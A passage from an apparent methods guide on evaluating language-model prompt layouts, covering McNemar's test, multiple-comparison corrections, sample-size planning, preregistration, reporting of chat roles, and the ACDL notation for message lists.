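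First, though, it should check whether the gain in recall could be due to chance. McNemar's test does this by comparing the two configurations document by document:

| 200 relevant documents | Alternative found it | Alternative missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Default found it | 142 | 8 |
| Default missed it | 22 | 28 |

The 142 documents that both found and the 28 that both missed say nothing about which configuration is better. The test uses only the other 30. If the configurations were equally good, each of these 30 would be equally likely to fall on either side, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8, in either direction:

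p = 2 × [ C(30,0) + C(30,1) + … + C(30,8) ] / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.016,

where C(30,k) is the number of ways to choose k documents out of 30.

The p-value of 0.016 is not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, though it would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 if this were the only comparison. The team compared 26 alternatives with the default and picked this one because its recall was the highest. If none of the 26 really differed from the default, a threshold of 0.05 would still produce 1.3 false positives on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.05/26, or about 0.0019, which is well below 0.016.

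Holm's procedure is a less strict correction. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/26, the next with 0.05/25 and so on, and stops at the first failure. A p-value of 0.016 here would pass only if at least 23 of the other comparisons had smaller p-values that also passed.

With the shortlist of four, the team would have made three comparisons and the threshold would have been 0.0167, so the same result would have narrowly passed. The higher threshold is valid only if the team writes the shortlist before seeing any scores. If it drops 23 configurations after seeing their scores, it has still made those comparisons.

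The team has good evidence that the alternative selects more irrelevant documents and weaker evidence that it finds more relevant ones. The table doesn't show how many false alarms the two configurations share. In the least favourable case they share none, so the alternative alone selects 70 irrelevant documents and the default alone selects 30. Even then, p is about 0.00008, well below 0.0019.

The version of the test matters when a result is close to the threshold. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, uses an approximation with a correction for small counts, followed by Holm's procedure. For the 22 to 8 split, that approximation is

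χ² = (|22 − 8| − 1)² / (22 + 8) = 5.63,

which gives a p-value of about 0.018. The difference from 0.016 is small, but it would reverse the verdict for the shortlist of four. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, describes a real case of this kind, a comparison of two models on 10,042 questions in which an approximate test gave 0.049 and the exact test 0.054. The team should therefore name its test in advance.

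McNemar's test doesn't apply directly to precision or F1, because both depend on relevant and irrelevant documents together. For these metrics, the team can use a bootstrap, which means drawing 500 documents at random from its 500, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the difference between the configurations. Doing this thousands of times shows how much the difference varies.

### Confirming the result on fresh documents

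A confirmation test involves one planned comparison, so its threshold is 0.05 again. It also needs enough documents. Kotawala gives the standard formula for a paired comparison:

N = (z₁ + z₂)² σ² / δ².

Here δ is the difference to detect and σ² is the variance of the difference on a single document. For a threshold of 0.05 and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84.

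In the example, δ is 0.07. The configurations disagreed on 30 of the 200 relevant documents, or 15%, so σ² is 0.15 − 0.07² = 0.145. The formula gives about 233 relevant documents, or about 580 documents in total if 40% are relevant.

This estimate is optimistic because the highest score among 26 alternatives is probably partly due to luck. If the real difference is 5 points and the configurations disagree at the same rate, the team needs about 460 relevant documents. It would need about the same number to detect the original 7-point difference at the Bonferroni threshold for 26 comparisons.

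Some sample-size calculators can lead users to test too few items. In one case Kotawala works through, 1,028 items are needed, but three common tools lead to an answer of 515 if the user applies a familiar shortcut for paired data. Large benchmarks can also be too small. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, but the formula requires more than that for four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in its top ten.

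Suppose the team tests both configurations on 600 fresh documents, 240 of them relevant. The default finds 177 of the relevant documents and the alternative finds 186. Twelve are found only by the default and 21 only by the alternative. The alternative's gain in recall has shrunk from 7 points to less than 4, and the exact p-value is 0.16. The alternative also raises 80 false alarms, compared with 36 for the default. The alternative may still have slightly better recall, but the team has no good reason to switch, so it keeps the default.

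### Writing down the plan first

Readers can't tell from a final score how many configurations a team tried. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) draws a parallel between p-hacking, in which researchers adjust an analysis until it gives a significant result, and changing prompts until the results fit a hypothesis. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) defines the risk for studies that use models to label data as the probability that a configuration picked at random from the reasonable ones leads to a false conclusion. By that definition, a researcher can be misled without searching for a favourable result.

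Differences between prompts can be large enough to change a study's conclusion. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) used a Mistral model to label the stance of texts on abortion. The model labelled 37.1% of the texts as opposed with one prompt and 53.9% with another; the correct figure was 67.5%. Both prompts were sensible choices, but both estimates were far too low, so agreement between them would not have shown that either was right. The paper recommends reporting the prompt and the model as parts of the measuring instrument. These prompts differed in wording, so the 16.8-point gap doesn't indicate how much roles matter.

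Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypotheses and methods before they collect data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for studies of language models. Researchers use it to record the exact text of the system message, user instructions and examples, along with the model's full identifier, the API version and the date of access. They must also list every variant they plan to test and later report the results for all of them.

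Vaccaro simulated a study of anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. The simulation covered 2,430 combinations of model, system prompt, question and other choices. The models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse, depending on the combination.

Vaccaro argues that researchers can try hundreds of versions that never appear in the paper, so the ease of repeating such experiments makes the problem worse. This is a reply to the objection that registering them achieves little because they are so easy to repeat. A harder objection is that a team can try many versions first and register only the one that worked. The template therefore includes a question about how many prompts and models the team tried in its pilot, though a dishonest team could lie.

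*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) gives a fixed list of 11 configurations, which vary the instructions, examples, batching and sampling settings. It also sets thresholds in advance for deciding when a configuration has produced a false effect, then reports how the results change under other thresholds. A study of chat roles could likewise fix its shortlist and its smallest difference of interest in advance, then report how its results change under other values of that difference.

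### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to send the same messages and to judge how the team chose them.

| Item to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Full message list, with the role of each message | The words alone don't show where each part went |
| Rendered prompt, or the version of the chat template | The same messages can produce different text |
| Model identifier and API version | A product name can cover several models |
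| Dates of the requests | Providers change their rules and models |
| Intermediary service, if any | It may merge, move or relabel messages |
| Default text | The model may have received a sentence the team didn't write |
| Configurations tried, including in pilots | The threshold for significance depends on the number |
| How the team chose one | The winner of a search has an inflated score |
| Spread of scores across configurations | A single score hides how much the choice mattered |

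If a closed API doesn't expose the rendered prompt, the team should say so. For an open-weight model, the team can publish the template file and one complete rendered example. The team should report the lowest and highest scores across configurations, and preferably the score of every configuration, because one broken layout can make the range misleadingly wide.

Such a statement can be short if the full messages and scores are in a supplement. This one describes the invented study, with an invented model:

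> We screened documents with ExampleLM 2 (identifier examplelm-2-2026-09-14, API version 3) from 2 to 6 November 2026. We called the developer's API directly, at temperature 0, and requested one answer per document. A system message held the instruction, and one user message held three worked examples followed by the document. The API's documentation mentions no default text, but we could not check this because the API does not show the rendered prompt. We tested 27 role configurations on 500 development documents, with the same wording and order in each, and had run no earlier pilots. Recall ranged from 58% to 82% and F1 from 0.61 to 0.79. We chose the configuration with the highest F1, as planned. On 600 fresh documents, it had 74% recall and 83% precision, while the configuration with the highest development recall had 78% recall (exact McNemar p = 0.16) and 70% precision. The supplement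 contains the full message list and the scores of all 27 configurations.

### What published studies report

Some studies describe the roles they used in a sentence or two. Fung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic evaluation of in-context learning in large language models*, had 20 models classify antibodies from their amino acid sequences. They state that they put every prompt in the user role unless otherwise specified. They also ran each prompt five times, applied a Bonferroni correction and named the services they used. For instance, they ran Llama 3 8B on their own hardware for one task and through Replicate for two others.

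In one experiment by Fung and colleagues, models first counted the amino acids in a sequence and then classified it. The researchers returned the models' own counts, which contained errors, in assistant messages. In another version, they corrected the counts by hand and put them in user messages. Accuracy was lower with the corrected counts, a result they call paradoxical. But the role changed along with the numbers, so it could be part of the reason. Readers can notice this only because the paper reports which role was used for each set of counts.

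Potu, Murthy and colleagues (2025) give a fuller description in *Ontology-conformal recognition of materials entities using language models*, a study of finding technical terms in papers on metal fatigue. The system message gave the model a persona and the subject area, and a user message named the type of term to find. Ten examples followed as alternating user and assistant messages, and the sentence to label came in a final user message. A figure shows the messages with their roles. Another team could rebuild this layout without guessing, although the study didn't test whether another layout would have worked better.

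Careful reporting can still leave out chat roles. *The AI interviewer* (Panfilova, Bolshev and colleagues, 2026) compared six models as interviewers in psychology research and published a reproducibility checklist that covers the intermediary service (OpenRouter), the period of the calls, the model identifiers, the temperature and the number of retries, but not chat roles. The paper says that all the models received the same system prompts and role instructions. This makes the models easier to compare, but readers still can't tell which message contained which text.

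The checklist also shows the value of exact identifiers. It lists a model as DeepSeek Chat V3.1, but the identifier beside it ends in "v3-0324", which seems to belong to a different release. This model made 45 formatting errors in three interviews, and the researchers stopped testing it. OpenRouter automatically chose a provider for each call, and the checklist doesn't name the providers, so readers can't tell whether the errors came from the model or from how a provider ran it.

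### A notation for message lists

Describing messages in prose becomes unwieldy when an application adds more at every step, as AI agents do. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg, 2026) proposes a notation called the Agentic Context Description Language (ACDL). Each message starts with a letter for its role: S for system, U for user, A for assistant and T for tool. Names in capitals stand for fixed text. The prefix "env" marks input from outside the application, and "@T" means the current step.

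Three of the layouts on the team's shortlist look like this:

| Configuration | ACDL |
|---|---|
| Everything in one user message | `U: { INSTRUCTION EXAMPLES env.document[@T] }` |
| Instruction in a system message | `S: INSTRUCTION` then `U: { EXAMPLES env.document[@T] }` |
| Instruction and examples in a system message | `S: { INSTRUCTION EXAMPLES }` then `U: env.document[@T]` |

For the chat-turn layout, the notation uses a loop to repeat a user message and an assistant message for each example. It can also use conditions to mark text that appears only at certain steps, such as a reminder when an agent is in planning mode.

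ACDL requires a letter marking each message's role, so an author can't leave the role out. DeepSeek's technical report for its V4 models didn't give the message roles, so Peleg Pelc and colleagues had to infer them when they translated its diagrams into ACDL.

ACDL records structure but not exact wording, so a study still needs to publish its prompts. It also has no letter for the developer role and doesn't cover tool definitions that an application sends in a separate field. A study of roles would have to add a note about each of these gaps.

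Peleg Pelc and colleagues also used the notation to compare seven ways of giving GPT-4 Turbo its history on a set of reasoning and coding tasks. Two of the seven differed only in whether tool results came in tool messages or user messages. The model solved 72.78% of the reasoning tasks with tool messages and 74.37% with user messages, and 54.41% of the coding tasks with either. The percentages fit a total of 316 reasoning tasks, in which case the difference is five tasks and could easily be chance.

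The choice among the seven layouts had little effect on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Peleg Pelc and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's short, simple tasks and expect larger effects in longer-running agents, though they didn't test any.
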